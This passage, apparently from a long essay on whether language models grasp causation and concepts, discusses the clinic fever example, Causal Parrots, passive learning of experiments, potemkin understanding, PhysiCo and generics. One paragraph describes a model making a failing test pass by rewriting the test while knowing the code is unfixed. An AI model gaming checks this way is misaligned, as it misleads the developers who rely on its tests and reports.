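| A drug takes away any fever. How likely is a high reading? | 0 | 0.125 |

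The two models differ only in the last two rows, which are both about interventions. So a program with the backwards model would still use "fever" correctly, in the sense of identifying which patients have one, as long as nobody interfered with the thermometers or the fevers.

The third row also shows that asking about an intervention isn't always enough. The backwards model gives the right answer about tea and infection, because in both models infection comes before the reading.

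Suppose a patient has an infection and a fever. Would he have had a fever if he hadn't caught the infection? Only 5% of uninfected people have fevers, but we also know that this man has a fever when infected, and that could change the answer.

If infections never prevent fevers, everyone who would have had a fever anyway is among the 80% who have one when infected. The probability that this patient is one of them is 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25%. But infection might instead suppress fever in everyone who would have one without an infection. Then none of them would be both infected and feverish, so the probability would be 0. Both possibilities fit all the observations at the clinic and would fit the results of any experiment that infected some patients at random and counted the fevers. We can answer the counterfactual question only if we know something about how fevers arise in individual people.

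### The child and the faulty wiring

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives an example of someone who knows the cause of something without understanding why it happened. A young child asks why his house burned down, and his father tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. His father is right and the child has good reason to trust him, so the child now knows the cause. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Nature and Value of Knowledge*, Pritchard holds that understanding is distinct from knowledge, and that understanding, not knowledge, has a distinctive kind of value.

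The child might pass a careless test of causal understanding. Asked whether the house would have burned down if the wiring had been sound, he can say "no", because that is roughly what his father's word "caused" implies. He would have trouble with other questions, such as whether switching off the electricity would have saved the house, whether painting the wires would have, or whether a toaster with a damaged cable is dangerous.

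Alison Hills wrote in 2016 that when you grasp the relation between a cause and its effect, "you have that relationship under your control." You can explain why something happened, do the same in similar cases, and work out what will follow when you learn that the cause is present. The child lacks this ability, and memorising a longer explanation wouldn't give it to him. He could learn to recite that current overheats a damaged wire until the insulation catches fire, and still be unable to apply this to the toaster.

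Some philosophers think that understanding why something happened is just knowing a good explanation of it. On their view, the child needs more facts about wires and heat, but no reasoning ability beyond the ordinary kind that knowing an explanation already involves. A test can be useful without settling this, since on either view a person who understands the fire can answer the question about the toaster and the child can't.

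Similar cases can involve things that no earlier example mentioned. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) point out that people readily apply what they know about cups to bowls, and that the usual mathematical models of causation handle this kind of transfer awkwardly. They also note that people manage well with rough and incomplete causal models. They count a model as causal if it treats acting on the world differently from observing it.

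These ideas suggest a testable definition. A thinker grasps a causal relation to the extent that it can work out what would and wouldn't change under interventions on the things involved, including interventions nobody has described to it. This definition excludes a thinker that expects everything connected with fever to change whenever the fever does. It also excludes the child who has learned his answers by heart, because he can't work out the effects of interventions he hasn't been told about. Counterfactual questions about particular cases test the same ability but are harder. Grasp in this sense comes in degrees, and a nurse can have a lot of it without knowing how the brain regulates body temperature.

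### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models have no such grasp and only repeat causal facts from their training text. They start from a theorem about Pearl's levels, that purely observational data can't settle questions about interventions without added causal assumptions, as the clinic's two models illustrate. Language models often answer causal questions correctly, even though learning by observing text might seem to leave them unable to answer any.

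Their explanation is that text contains statements of causal facts. We could discover that altitude affects temperature by taking measurements on many mountains, or we could read it in Wikipedia. A model that reads enough encyclopedia articles can learn that questions about whether altitude affects temperature tend to go with the answer "yes". It has learned a correlation between sentences, without learning anything from measurements of altitude and temperature.

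Zečević and colleagues make this precise with an example about chocolate. In 2012 Franz Messerli reported that countries whose people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.791. National wealth could plausibly explain both. In a simplified version, three fair coins decide what happens in each country:

- The country eats a lot of chocolate if the chocolate coin and the wealth coin both land heads.
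- It has many laureates if the prize coin and the wealth coin both land heads.

A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of the chocolate-loving ones do, because their wealth coin must have landed heads. Forcing a country to eat more chocolate wouldn't affect its other two coins, so its chance of having many laureates would stay at a quarter.

Zečević and colleagues then describe another model with a single variable, whose value is the diagram "chocolate ← wealth → laureates". Anyone who observes this diagram can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, and conclude that forcing people to eat chocolate would not change the number of laureates. They call this a *meta* causal model, because observing it answers questions about interventions in the original model. An encyclopedia can work in the same way. Reading it is a kind of observation, but some of its sentences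 describe what would happen if someone intervened.

They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training text and giving that answer reduces its training error. But in their own example, the answer "a quarter" isn't in the diagram. To work it out, a reader has to know that forcing a change has no effect where there is no arrow, and combine this with the proportion of countries that have many laureates. A reader who could do the same with an unfamiliar diagram would be reasoning about causes rather than reciting facts about them. Training on text could therefore lead a model either to recite or to reason, and the theorem doesn't establish which has happened.

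The experiments by Zečević and colleagues don't settle the question either. They tested only whether models gave the right causal answers, and a system that reasoned well about causes would give them too. Zečević and colleagues say that proving the conjecture would require finding the relevant causal facts in the training data and showing that repeating them was the best way to reduce training error, which they consider close to impossible.

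The results are now mainly of historical interest. One set had 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, Luminous 50% and Meta's OPT 20%, although always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got them all right, but earlier versions of the paper were online before it was trained, so its training data may have included the questions. On 36 questions about everyday physics, GPT-3 scored 61% and GPT-4 about 90%.

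GPT-4 also answered all six questions about chains of invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". It can't have been repeating facts about what a Quab causes, because there aren't any. But it may have learned the form of the argument from other examples, and six short questions are very little evidence. Researchers have since built much larger tests of causal inference.

### Whether text is only observation

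Pearl objects to machine learning more generally, writing that a system that optimises some property of its data "while making no reference to the world outside the data" stays at the level of association. Lange and Kording agree that more data of the same kind doesn't help. For example, students who spend the least time on their problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but this doesn't mean that struggling students should work less, since able students may finish sooner. Data on a million more students would show the same pattern. To interpret it, we need expert knowledge about which explanations are plausible or a different kind of data, such as experimental results.

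Text contains both the results of experiments and explanations of them. A report of a drug trial describes what happened when researchers gave some patients paracetamol and others a placebo, and a textbook explains why. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that Pearl's objection confuses passive learning with learning from observational data. Someone who reads about an experiment instead of running it is learning passively, but the data are still experimental because of how the researchers produced them.

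In the clinic example, a learner that had only records of readings and fevers couldn't rule out the backwards model, however many records it read. But suppose it also read a story by someone who once held a thermometer in hot tea to get off school. The reading was 40°C, and he felt well. That one story is strong evidence against the idea that high readings cause fevers, provided the learner takes it as a report of what happens to people and thermometers. Training to predict text somewhat favors treating the story this way, because doing so would help a model predict what happens when his mother feels his forehead in the next sentence.

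Reports of interventions can still mislead. Doctors give paracetamol mainly to people with high temperatures, so ordinary medical records might show that patients who take it are hotter than those who don't. Text also contains false causal claims. For centuries, physicians wrote that bleeding a patient would relieve a fever, and a model trained on both their books and modern ones would need a way to distinguish the true claims from the false ones. People face the same problem, but they can sometimes test a claim themselves.

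Another difficulty arises when a model writes text. In hospital notes, "39.4" usually appears because someone took a patient's temperature. If a model makes up that number and then infers from it that the patient has an infection, it repeats the mistake in the tea example by treating a reading it produced as one it observed. Pedro Ortega and colleagues have analysed how hidden causes can mislead systems that learn by imitation. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the remedy from Ortega's team requires an expert to be available during training, because a record of the expert's past actions isn't enough.

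### Learning to experiment by watching

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a program trained only on examples of experiments could carry out its own. They trained it to imitate an expert by predicting the expert's next move, without ever acting itself. The expert worked with systems of five variables, labelled A to E, which affected one another differently in each system. The expert first set each variable in turn to see how the others changed, then used the results to make one chosen variable as high as possible.

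In the training systems, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the program act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E, and asked it to raise E. It did almost as well as possible. Its choices also matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four shortcuts, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

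The program couldn't have been reciting the fact that D affects E, because D had never affected E before. It had learned how to find out what affects what. It still had to intervene in each new system, because observation alone wasn't enough. The result is consistent with Pearl's theorem but goes against his suggestion that a system that learns passively can't reason about experiments.

The researchers ran a similar test on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had learned only to predict text. The task involved objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The model earned a reward by picking the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature mattered. It could first change some objects and see which choices earned a reward. The researchers gave it four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered, then tested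 it on cases where the third did. It could solve these cases only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

This is weaker evidence than the five-variable result because the model chose from a short list of actions, and the researchers had selected the worked examples that produced the best performance on the two familiar features. Even the five-variable systems had far fewer variables than a human body, and none contained loops, in which an effect influences its own cause.

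Another of their experiments shows that programs can learn from explanations what rewards leave unclear. They trained programs on objects that were unique in colour, shape and texture all at once, so the rewards didn't indicate which feature mattered. Some programs also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape, and others explanations that mentioned texture. When different objects were later unique in different features, each program chose by the feature its explanations had mentioned. But since the rewards were the same, a program would presumably have followed a wrong explanation just as readily.

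Knowing how to discover causes is also different from knowing what they are. A model could learn from scientific papers how to run a good trial and still be wrong about whether a particular drug lowers fevers. If it had no way to act, it couldn't run the trial to find out.

### Being told and trying things out

Zečević and colleagues suggest that understanding means learning from physical measurements, and that reading an article lacks this. Their standard is too strict, because it would exclude most of what people understand. Hardly anyone has compared the temperatures at different altitudes, and Zečević and colleagues admit that people usually just recall that it is colder higher up. The standard would also exclude what blind people have learned about colour from being told.

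Pritchard's child was also told the truth and didn't understand it. He needs someone to explain that a damaged wire can get hot and that hot things can set fire to what is around them, and he can learn this without taking measurements. The explanation would help because he already knows something about heat, perhaps from touching a radiator. A system trained on text has processed far more explanations than he has heard, but it didn't start with experiences like his. The parrot argument shows only that repeating explanations isn't enough for understanding, not that such a system can't combine them to answer new questions.

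Many current models can also try things out, at least when they repair software. But a model that changes two lines of code at once breaks Woodward's fourth condition and can't tell which change mattered. Lange and Kording note that intervening makes causal learning much easier. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that learn partly by acting to develop more reliable causal strategies than models that only read. Chatbots can also now run statistical programs on tables of data, so Zečević and colleagues' complaint that language models couldn't process real measurements is out of date.

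This training gives a model direct evidence about software but none about fevers. It might learn a general habit of separating what it has done from what it has observed, which could help with fevers too, but this depends on what its developers reward. A model that makes a failing test pass by rewriting the test is like someone who cools the thermometer instead of the patient. If its developers check only whether the test passes, they will reward it for this. The model may still know that it hasn't fixed the code, just as the boy with the hot tea knew that he didn't have a fever.

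## Defining a concept and applying it

Teachers rely on step 2, the inference from correct use to having the concept, whenever they set an exam. A student who defines "haiku" correctly and identifies a few examples gets credit for understanding haikus in general, although she hasn't been tested on most poems. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to explain why this inference works for people and tested whether it also works for language models.

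### Why short exams work on people

Their explanation is that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and do so consistently. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku should have eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner who knows the usual mistakes can choose questions that expose them.

Suppose people made only two mistakes about haikus. Some thought a haiku had a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, and others thought any three-line poem was a haiku. An examiner would need to ask only whether a certain 5-8-5 poem is a haiku. Students who made either mistake would say "yes", so a student who said "no" would have to understand the concept. But a program that answered "no" to every poem would also pass, because the examiner had no reason to guard against a mistake that no student makes.

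In symbols, let X be all the pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that gives each piece a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. Call the correct interpretation f₀, and let H be the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a set S of pieces from X for which

if f is in H and f(x) = f₀(x) for every x in S, then f = f₀,

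and from which we couldn't drop any piece. In words, it is a set of questions that only a person who understands the concept would answer correctly. A model has *potemkin understanding* if

f(x) = f₀(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f₀.

Such a model passes the keystone but has the wrong interpretation of the concept. Every x that it gets wrong is called a *potemkin*, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

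Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone is a valid test for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. This condition is stricter than necessary, since an exam would still work if models made only some of the mistakes that people make. An exam can fail when models make mistakes that people don't, because examiners don't write questions to catch them.

Research on mathematics teaching fits the claim that people's mistakes are systematic. *MalruleLib* (2026) represents students' misconceptions as rules that a computer can carry out, which would make little sense if students made mistakes at random. Language models solved 65.7% of its problems, but they were right only 40.5% of the time when predicting how a student with a particular misconception would answer a new type of problem. Models therefore often fail to predict human mistakes, though these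 results don't show whether their own mistakes are different from people's.

Human exams can also mislead us about models because a model may have been trained on the questions. Tufino (2026) points out that the standard tests of physics concepts have been public for years and probably appear in training data.

### Seven models and 32 concepts

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025, to define 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then gave it three kinds of task:

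- Classifying meant saying whether an example was a true instance of the concept.
- Generating meant producing an instance that met extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
- Editing meant changing something so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for example by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

In one case, GPT-4o explained correctly that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme. Researchers then asked it to complete a verse whose first line ended in "out", and it ended the third line with "soft". When they asked whether those two words rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they don't.

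The overall *potemkin rates* were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The rate for generating and editing is the share of answers that were wrong, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that share for classifying so that guessing, which would get half the answers right, would score 1. The classifying rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the classifications were wrong.

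Mancoridis and colleagues state that they doubled the classification values, and their detailed results show that they did not double the generating and editing values. Each model edited one post for each of the 11 biases, so one mistake gives an error rate of 1/11, or 0.09. Gemini 2.0 has this rate, which would be impossible if the editing values had been doubled, because one mistake would then give 0.18. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, a critic complains that the doubling inflates the results and halves all three rates to get 28%, 20% and 20%. Only the 28% is correct. The models got about 40% of the generating and editing tasks wrong.

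(The conference version of the paper has a separate slip. There, Mancoridis and colleagues give the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the seven models' rates average 0.55.)

With the doubling removed, the average share of wrong answers across the seven models varies a lot between subjects:

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
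| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models seem to have understood the game theory concepts better than the 71% implies. They classified examples from game theory more accurately than examples from the other two subjects, and the generating tasks in game theory were fiddly. One asked for a table of nine pairs of payoffs, all different numbers, with an exact number of outcomes in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. A model could understand that idea and still make a mistake in arranging the numbers. Each model also did only nine of these generating tasks.

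Some of the literary tasks may also have been hard because language models receive tokens rather than sounds. Haikus, sonnets, slant rhymes and anapests all depend on how words sound, and working from tokens makes it harder to count syllables or find a rhyme, however well the model understands poetry. In Millière and Buckner's terms, failures on these tasks could be failures of performance rather than competence.

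### Whether people would do better

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. To argue that the tasks weren't too hard, they show mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they chose those examples themselves. The LessWrong critic guesses that people who could define the concepts would be wrong less than 20–30% of the time. This seems plausible for haikus, but less so for tables of payoffs.

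The critic also objects that students often memorise definitions they can't use. This doesn't refute the theory, because if people can define haikus without understanding them, a definition of "haiku" is not a keystone. But it does affect the experiment, because if a definition isn't a keystone, a model that defines a concept and misapplies it is showing a kind of misunderstanding that people have too. Students do the same after cramming for an exam, as do most of us when we think we can explain how a zip works.

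Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this by simulating stricter keystones, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition. They then measured how often models that passed also answered all ten further questions about the concept correctly. Requiring more correct classifications improved the results only modestly. However, this is a demanding standard, because a model that was right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

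The answers counted as correct in the material on psychological biases are open to reasonable dispute. The material is 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. For each post, three psychologists hired through a freelancing site judged whether the writer showed each of two biases, and the majority decided. In one post, a man is upset that his girlfriend is secretive about her phone, and the psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, which means assuming that other people act more selfishly than oneself. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, got 9% of the game theory classifications wrong but 41% of those about biases. It may be much worse at interpreting people's behavior than at interpreting tables, or some of the answers counted as correct may be doubtful.

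Even so, the experiment is good evidence against step 2 when "correct use" means giving a definition. These models defined nearly everything correctly, so a correct definition was of little help in predicting which concepts they would misapply. The error rates may no longer hold, since all seven models are old and nobody seems to have published a newer run.

### Models that disagree with themselves

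A model might misapply a concept because its understanding is consistent but slightly wrong, like that of the student who believes in the 5-8-5 pattern, or because it has conflicting ideas of the concept. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model what it had written and asked whether this was an example of the concept. They again doubled the share of disagreements so that random guessing would score 1.

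The average score for *incoherence* was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while o3-mini scored only 0.03. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, which means it contradicted itself slightly more often than expected by chance.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models misapply concepts partly because they use them inconsistently. This explanation fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet much better than DeepSeek-R1. R1 contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but got about 24% of the classifying tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong, so incoherence can't explain most of its mistakes. R1 might instead be consistently wrong, like the student with the wrong syllable count, who would score 0 for incoherence because he would accept his own incorrect haikus.

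The formal definition of a potemkin doesn't quite cover incoherence either. The function f describes which texts a model would accept, but not what it would write. A model, like a good critic, could accept exactly the right poems as haikus and still write bad ones.

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't need human markers. The test begins with a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If a model answers it correctly, the model writes five more questions on the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The model then marks all these answers without being told which ones were altered. The score is twice the share it marks wrongly.

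One of the exam questions was about people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents. Claude correctly called them second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, where one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, and answered that they would be third cousins. This is also correct, because their nearest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents, but Claude later marked the answer wrong.

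The average score was 0.62, which means the models marked about 31% of answers wrongly. o3-mini, the most coherent model on the other test, did slightly worse, at 0.66. The LessWrong critic was puzzled that models trained to reason became more coherent without doing better here. One possible explanation is that the automated test depends heavily on proofreading, whereas the incoherence test only asked whether something was, say, an example of a slant rhyme. In the automated test, half of the answers were supposed to contain an error that the model had deliberately made hard to spot. If o3-mini had marked all the good answers correctly but missed two-thirds of the planted errors, it would have scored about 0.67.

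Mancoridis and colleagues describe these scores as a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because they don't count cases where a model marks its own wrong answer as right. But some of the disagreements may not be about concepts. The instructions told the model to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, so it could reject one over a slip in arithmetic. And if the model failed to introduce a real error when asked to, marking the altered answer as correct would count against it. The true rate of conceptual mistakes could therefore be lower than the score.

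### Physics in coloured squares

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) compares what models can say about a concept with whether they can recognise it in a picture. The title refers to a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender and colleagues suggested that language models repeat words by correlation without understanding them. Its test, PhysiCo, covers 52 concepts from school physics, such as gravity, buoyancy and inertia.

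The models did very well on verbal tasks. GPT-4 read Wikipedia definitions with the concept's name hidden and picked the right name from four options 95% of the time. It also described each concept and gave examples, and human markers found no factual errors in the descriptions.

The picture problems were harder. Each showed three pairs of grids of coloured squares, and the second grid in each pair showed the first after a change. For gravity, one pair might show an apple dropping from a tree. The model had to choose which of four concepts the pairs illustrated. The researchers drew the grids for the "core" problems to illustrate a concept. For the "associative" problems, they took puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), an existing collection, and labelled them with whatever concept the puzzles brought to mind.

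| | Core problems (test set) | Associative problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, grids as text | 28.2% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o, grids as images | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o3-mini, grids as text | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, grids as text | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| People | 89.5% | 77.8% |

The best model scored 43 percentage points below people on the core problems and about 23 points below them on the others. Unlike the potemkin study, PhysiCo has a proper human comparison, although the participants could ask GPT-4o to define any concept they weren't sure of.

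To check whether the models just had trouble reading grids, the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe the objects in 60 pairs of grids and say what had changed. It got 86.7% of the pairs completely right, and they concluded that reading wasn't the main problem. But each problem had three pairs. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, it would read all three correctly only about 65% of the time, so misreading could account for some of the gap. Training two small models on grids didn't help them, but both were close to guessing before and after, so this shows little about larger models.

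DeepSeek-R1's results suggest another explanation. The model tended to look for an exact rule that turned the first grid into the second. This worked for the associative problems, because ARC puzzles have exact rules. Most of the core problems don't, since an apple, for example, can fall from anywhere on the tree. R1 seems to have treated the core problems as if they had exact rules, which is different from not understanding gravity.

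Choosing the right label also requires knowing how people picture things. Squares moving down the page suggest gravity to us because we draw the ground at the bottom. A model could know a good deal about what gravity does without making that connection. Success would also be hard to interpret. *ARCANA* (2026), a newer collection of grid puzzles, includes one based on Kepler's second law that can be solved without knowing the law. A solver only has to notice what stays the same from one grid to the next.

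Leading models no longer have much trouble with grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs ARC, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark based on the original puzzles. Solving those puzzles requires producing the right grid, not naming the concept it resembles, so the score doesn't measure performance on PhysiCo. Current models would probably still do much better on PhysiCo than those in the table, but there doesn't appear to be a published test of this.

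### The counterexample game

A definition can also be wrong in ways that only unusual cases reveal. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying what you owe, and Socrates asks whether you should return a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. Philosophers still test definitions this way. One proposes a definition, another finds a case it gets wrong, and the first tries to repair the definition.

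Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models play both parts. The game began with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for a friend. To find a good counterexample, a model has to recognise that a case falls under the concept although the definition excludes it, or that a case falls outside the concept although the definition includes it. This requires knowing more about the concept than the definition states, so a model that had only memorised definitions should do badly.

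Some of the counterexamples were good. Claude Opus 4.5 challenged the definition of a game as an activity done for fun by describing a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. All five human judges, who were philosophers, linguists or philosophy students, accepted this. They rejected another case about a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. It was supposed to show that neighbours needn't live close together, but two miles can be close in the countryside.

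Of the 60 counterexamples that Opus 4.5 wrote, the human judges accepted 32% on average, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. When a judge and the model disagreed, the model had nearly always accepted a counterexample that the judge rejected (96 of 108 cases). The judges often disagreed with one another too, so the right answer isn't always clear, but the model was plainly too lenient by philosophers' standards.

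Repairing the definitions didn't work well either. In the longest version, three older models took turns for 50 rounds, and Opus 4.5 judged the results. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% at the start to 9% by the end. Valid counterexamples should become rarer as a definition improves, but these definitions had mostly stopped improving. The models kept adding exceptions to answer objections that were often mistaken. Showing them the earlier rounds made no real difference.

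Some definitions also changed repeatedly. For example, over ten rounds, Opus 4.5's definition of an expert went back and forth about four times between requiring her to understand the principles of her subject and requiring only that she know a lot about it.

Drucker and Mahowald didn't ask people to play the game for comparison. They note that philosophers have improved their definitions over long periods, but a few philosophers given an afternoon might do no better than the models. Wittgenstein thought that nobody could define "game" by listing conditions that all games and only games meet, yet most people can tell whether something is a game. The ability to define a concept therefore isn't a good guide to the ability to apply it, since people may apply a concept well without being able to define it, and the models in the potemkin study often defined concepts that they applied badly.

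### Where applying a concept requires causal knowledge

Most of these failures are weak evidence about causal knowledge, because most of the concepts aren't causal. A poem's syllables define it as a haiku rather than cause it to be one. Similarly, whether poker would still be a game if nobody enjoyed it is a question about what counts as a game, even though it sounds like a question about an intervention. A model could do badly on all such questions and still know causal facts, such as what lowers a fever.

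Recognising some psychological biases in someone's story can require a judgement about a counterfactual. A person commits the sunk cost fallacy when she irrationally carries on with something *because* of what she has already spent on it. To tell whether a man who sits through a dull play is committing the fallacy, we need to know whether he would have left if the ticket had been free. He might be staying because his sister is in the play.

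Inventing an example is easier in this respect, since the writer can state the cause: "I hate this play, but I paid £80 for the ticket." The models got 16% of the generating tasks about biases wrong, compared with 35% of the classifying tasks. We would expect this from a model that can write causal explanations but struggles to work them out from what people say. But the rates cover all eleven biases, including some that aren't obviously causal, such as black-and-white thinking. The doubtful labels on the Reddit posts could also have caused the difference.

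*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with causal knowledge more clearly involved. It separates questions about what someone believes, feels or intends from questions about what the person will do as a result. The gap is

accuracy on the first kind − accuracy on the second kind.

A model with a large gap can name a person's state of mind but not predict its effects. A small gap is harder to interpret because the model might be good at both or bad at both. Riemer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a model can be good at predicting what others will do without being good at adapting to them, or the reverse.

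A model can also have the relevant causal knowledge and fail to apply it. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tested whether models could build working circuits in the video game Minecraft. Giving them hints about facts they might have missed, such as how quickly a signal fades along a wire, roughly doubled every model's success rate, so ignorance of causes had been part of the problem. But a gap of 36% remained for Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model, and 57% for Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers attributed the remaining failures to other difficulties, such as reasoning about space, writing code and keeping track of a long task.

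Recent models also struggle to discover causal facts for themselves. *PhysMent* (2026) gave seven leading models 105 scenes in a physics simulator, where they could run experiments before answering questions. None got more than 67% right overall, although some scored above 80% on particular types of question. More rounds of experiments didn't reliably help, and some models got worse. A model that did poorly may have misunderstood the physics, but it may also have chosen uninformative experiments or lost track of its earlier results.

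## Telling what holds of a kind from what is merely common

A model might apply a concept to all the right cases and still not know which features of those cases matter. Nearly all airplanes have wings and most carry passengers, but people treat only wings as part of being an airplane. If having a concept includes grasping its general relations (step 3), a thinker with the concept of an airplane should be able to make this distinction.

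Linguists call sentences such as "airplanes have wings" *generics*. Whether people accept a generic doesn't depend only on how common the property is. They accept "lions have manes" but reject "lions are male", even though more lions are male than have manes. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, use a formula that Soo Hyun Ryu and colleagues fitted to people's ratings in 2022:

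A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C).

Here A is how acceptable the sentence is, from −3 to 3. P is the property's *prevalence*, or how likely a member of the kind is to have it, from 0 to 100. C is its *cue validity*, or how likely a thing with the property is to belong to the kind, from −3 to 3. Having a mane is a much better sign that an animal is a lion than being male is, so it has higher cue validity.

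If a property has a prevalence of only 10, the formula gives 0.71, a weak yes, when its cue validity is 2, but −2.47 when it is −1. At a prevalence of 90, the same cue validities give 2.31 and 1.53, so cue validity matters much less.

Prevalence and cue validity are both estimates of how often things occur together, so a learner could apply this rule by counting. The rule accounts for about 55% of the variation in people's ratings. Abassy and colleagues found that twelve language models combined the two quantities roughly as people do, though less clearly. A model can therefore accept many of the right generics without understanding what makes something an airplane.

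### Wings and passengers

The psychologist Sandeep Prasada argues that people also distinguish among the generics they accept. Wings have a *principled connection* to airplanes, meaning that an airplane has them because it is an airplane. Passengers have only a *statistical connection*, because they are common in airplanes but not part of what an airplane is.

One test is to add the phrase "because they are airplanes" to a statement about airplanes. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, had people rate statements from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). Adding the phrase lowered the average rating of "Airplanes have wings" only from 2.9 to 2.6, but lowered that of "Airplanes have passengers" from 1.8 to 0.6.

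Saying that something has wings because it is an airplane is slightly odd, since being an airplane doesn't cause it to have wings. Psychologists call this a *formal explanation*, which explains a feature by naming the kind, without mentioning a mechanism or purpose. Someone can accept it without knowing that wings provide lift.

Young children already distinguish what holds of a kind from what is merely common. In *The development of principled connections and kind representations*, Haward, Wagner and colleagues (2018) asked 76 children aged four to seven and 36 adults whether there was something wrong with a thing that lacked a property. Both groups often said yes when the property had a principled connection to the kind, such as barking for dogs, but almost never when the connection was statistical, such as being red for barns. The youngest children separated the two kinds of connection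 as sharply as the adults did.

A principled connection differs from a causal one. Haward and colleagues give the example "deer ticks carry Lyme disease", which people accept because the ticks can infect us. But a tick that doesn't carry the disease has nothing wrong with it, and carrying it isn't part of being a tick. Someone could know that ticks infect people without seeing a principled connection between ticks and the disease, or know that dogs bark because they are dogs without knowing how barking works.

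### Why association seemed too weak

Prasada and others have argued that nobody could learn the distinction by association. The strength of an association depends on how often two things occur together. "Airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" have the same grammatical form, so grammar doesn't show which connection is principled, and frequency doesn't either. Korman and Khemlani (2020), in *Teleological generics*, point out that "cars are for parking" seems false, although people park their cars as often as they drive them.

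What is true of a kind's members can also differ from what is supposed to be true of them. A child who sees many four-legged dogs can learn that dogs have four legs, but that alone doesn't tell her that a three-legged dog has something missing. Haward and colleagues compare this to Hume's problem of getting from "is" to "ought". They suspect the answer lies in a structure people bring to every kind they think about. *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations* (2021) separates this structure from what people know about any one kind, such as dogs or tables. According to Hu and colleagues, Prasada's work raises the possibility that an associative system couldn't represent the distinction at all.

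A child who starts with such a structure still has to work out that green belongs to cucumbers in a way that yellow doesn't belong to school buses. Haward and colleagues suggest that adults' speech might help. Adults say that dogs are "supposed to" have four legs, or that an animal has four legs "because it's a dog". They can also use "a dog has four legs" to talk about dogs in general, whereas "a barn is red" sounds like a remark about one barn.

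A language model's training text contains all of these clues, and probably others. Writers tend to explain why a dog has three legs but not why it has no collar, so a model would predict text better if it treated the two cases differently. Prasada's argument is therefore strong against a learner that records only how often words occur together, but much weaker against one that learns from whole sentences.

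### Eight language models and twelve more

Hu and colleagues tested whether language models distinguish principled from statistical properties. They collected 208 generics and had 84 people rate how true they were with and without the "because" phrase, how common each property was, and how strongly it suggested the kind. They then checked whether each model separated the two types of property after *controlling for prevalence*, which means statistically comparing properties as if they were equally common. Principled properties are usually more common, so without this adjustment a model that tracked only prevalence would appear to make the distinction. People's "because" ratings separated the two types almost as well after the adjustment as before.

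For six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, the researchers measured how similar the model's vectors for the noun and the property were. If u is the vector for "airplanes" and v the vector for "have wings", the similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

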